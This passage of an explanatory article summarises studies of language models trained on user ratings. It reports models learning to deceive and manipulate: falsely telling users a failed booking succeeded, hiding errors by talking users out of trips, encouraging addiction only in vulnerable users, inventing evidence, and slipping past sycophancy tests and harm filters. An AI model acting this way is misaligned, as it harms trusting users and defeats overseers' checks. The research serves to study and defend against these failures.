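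The advice setting is the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because users who take the risk always have a good experience. The booking setting is much more plausible. In one example, the model told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary, although the error message warned it not to give false information. Almost anybody, gullible or not, would give that answer a thumbs-up, because they would discover the problem only when they arrived at the restaurant.

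A rating given after the couple reached the restaurant would reflect the false booking. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm was no greater than with one or two steps. Even a ten-step conversation would end long before the couple arrived.

### How 2% of users can be enough

Most people who discuss an addiction with a chatbot presumably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, labelled as the model's memory. Gameable users' profiles described them as easily convinced by the chatbot or too dependent on it, while the others' described them as independent.

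When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It encouraged harmful habits in gameable users almost as much as when they made up a much larger share of the population.

These invented ratings show why training favours this and why averages hide it. Suppose the 98% rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate them 3 and 9.

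| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 | 0% |
| Harmful with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 100% |
| Harmful only with the 2% | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | 2% |

The targeted chatbot has the highest average rating, so it would win an A/B test. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would find 98% of them harmless, even though every gameable user was getting dangerous advice. Most users would have no reason to complain, unlike the people who received the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

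Harmful encouragement increases the model's reward only if the model can tell which users are gameable. If p is the chance that a particular user is gameable, the average reward is 8 − 5p for honest advice and 2 + 7p for encouragement, so encouragement is better only when p is above 50%. A model with no information about its users would give all of them honest advice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit for the same reason. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators in general.

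A single weak clue would not be enough either. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and 80% of them mention relying on the chatbot's advice, compared with 10% of other users. Someone who mentions it then has a 14% chance of being gameable, so honesty is still the model's better choice. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the chance to 57%, and encouragement becomes the better choice. A model with a long memory could therefore combine several weak clues and make targeting worthwhile.

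Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious clues, with half of the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others blue, the model learned to target gameable users even faster than with the original profiles. With no profiles and identical opening messages, the model had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Harmful behaviour toward the others would lower the model's ratings much more if only 2% of users were gameable, so the 2% result may depend on the unusually clear profiles.

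### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained with only gameable users, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

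The tests contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A model that encourages gambling only in people who depend on it would not be expected to praise a stranger's poem. In the comments on an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers guessed that adding gameable users' traits to the test prompts would produce much worse scores. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests occasionally on users' stored memories, and that this would catch some of the harm.

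Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check. When the researchers asked the therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one scratchpad it declared the doctors wrong. The researchers had never used the scratchpad in training, so they had not directly rewarded these excuses.

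### Safety data and automatic filters

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This reduced harm only slightly, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It also made the therapy model score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

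The second remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. For example, a judge might score encouragement of gambling from 0 to 10 and discard everything above 4. If users prefer a 4 to a 1, the remaining data still reward more encouragement, and no example penalises an 8. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. It would have been more useful for checking finished replies, where it could have blocked most of the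 harmful ones in these two settings.

In booking help, filtering led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this deception, although it could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding errors is deceptive. Users would probably miss it too. They would eventually discover a false reservation, but if they decide against the trip, they may never learn that the booking system was down.

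### Do larger models behave better?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, made half the simulated users gameable, and measured how much more harmful each model became towards those users than the rest.

Larger models developed a smaller gap in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but a larger one in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability, while in the advice setting the model had to infer from the user's writing style that they wanted approval. When the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one, the correlation moved towards the therapy result.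 Larger models seem to respond better to open warnings about a user, but they are also better at picking up subtle signs that flattery will work.

In therapy conversations with vulnerable users, two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, so size alone did not protect these users. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn a harmful answer only if it sometimes gave one to that prompt. Williams and colleagues selected the best ten of 160 conversations, which can pick out a much rarer harmful reply.

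Of seven existing safety tests, only a sycophancy test was a good predictor of which models would become harmful, and only in the advice setting. A company would therefore have to test its own product after training, because a good safety score beforehand is a poor guide to how feedback will change the model.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Simulated audiences can also reward dishonesty when no member has a harmful habit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version most people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons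 people gave.

The table shows the results with text feedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked for false content.

| Task and model | Win rate | False content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
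| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The prompts included instructions to stay truthful, but false content increased in five of the six rows. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts also increased. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

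The paper's headline figures make these changes look larger and more uniform than they are. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. Across 1,024 test articles, that is about 17 posts before training and 49 after, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 40% increase in misrepresentation by Qwen, however, is a rise from about 9 pitches to 13. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before.

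El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less honest, but how much depends on the audience and the task.

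The researchers also tested one of the trained models, a Llama, on real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% from simulated buyers. Neither this test nor Meta's test of click-trained adverts shows how people would react after discovering a false claim. El and Zou point out that real customers have other sources of information and may penalise false claims, which could make dishonesty less profitable than it was in the simulation.

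### Penalising invented evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for making a simulated juror more confident of a defendant's guilt. The models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. The researchers treated anything absent from the list as invented, which made false claims easier to count.

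With a juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after. The trained models raised the juror's confidence by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 before training for the smaller of the two main models. False claims were more common with a sceptical juror than with a neutral one, which suggests that models invent more when the listed evidence isn't persuasive enough.

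Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable reduced the use of those tactics at first, but the effect faded during training. In some cases a model's reasoning listed the forbidden tactics and its speech used them anyway.
- Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.
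- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by 55% to 57%. The gain in persuasiveness was only 26% to 27%, far less than without the penalty.
- Adding honest examples written by a stronger model before training with the penalty cut unacceptable tactics by 60% to 72%, with gains in persuasiveness of 31% to 49%.

These results suggest that the ability to identify false statements doesn't stop a model from making them when the reward favours them. Changing the reward works better, though it has a drawback. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The improvement may also be smaller than measured, because the same language model set the penalties and counted the remaining tactics, so the prosecutor could have learned tactics that this model failed to detect. A general chatbot would be even harder to police, because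 there is seldom a complete list of the facts it may use.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

Williams and colleagues wrote their gameable users to be exploitable. For example, the instructions for rating conversations about overspending said that the user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. A model trained on those ratings will learn to approve of overspending, so a critic could argue that the result was already in the prompt.

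Williams and colleagues reply that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback in some situations. People like to have their opinions confirmed, they rate answers before the consequences are clear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the first reason. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on human feedback made a model better at misleading real annotators about factual and coding questions.

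Real users rate a much smaller share of their conversations than simulated users do, but a popular chatbot has far more conversations. If 2% of users are gameable and 1% of conversations get a rating, a million conversations a day would yield 200 daily ratings from gameable users. According to the online summary, this absolute number probably matters more than the percentage, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris doesn't make up 5% of its training data.

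This answers the objection that gameable users are rare, but not the objection that real ones are less consistent and harder to recognise than simulated ones. Someone who wants encouragement to gamble on Friday may give the same answer a thumbs-down on Monday, after losing the money. Companies also usually combine user feedback with rewards for accuracy and safety, whereas the main experiments rewarded only the user's satisfaction. Simulated ratings can be unreliable too. Eshuijs and colleagues found that the model that supplied their rewards agreed poorly with a second language model.

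The simulations show that rewarding approval can be enough to teach manipulation, even when nobody intends it and the model starts out safe, but not how often this happens in products people use. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. Nobody has shown that the training caused those cases, and companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

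Repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, hard to justify ethically. A company that already trains on feedback could learn a lot without exposing anyone to new risks by testing its model before and after an update. Both versions would get the same messages, with invented profiles that differ only in how dependent the user seems, and the company would check whether the advice changes for the dependent ones.
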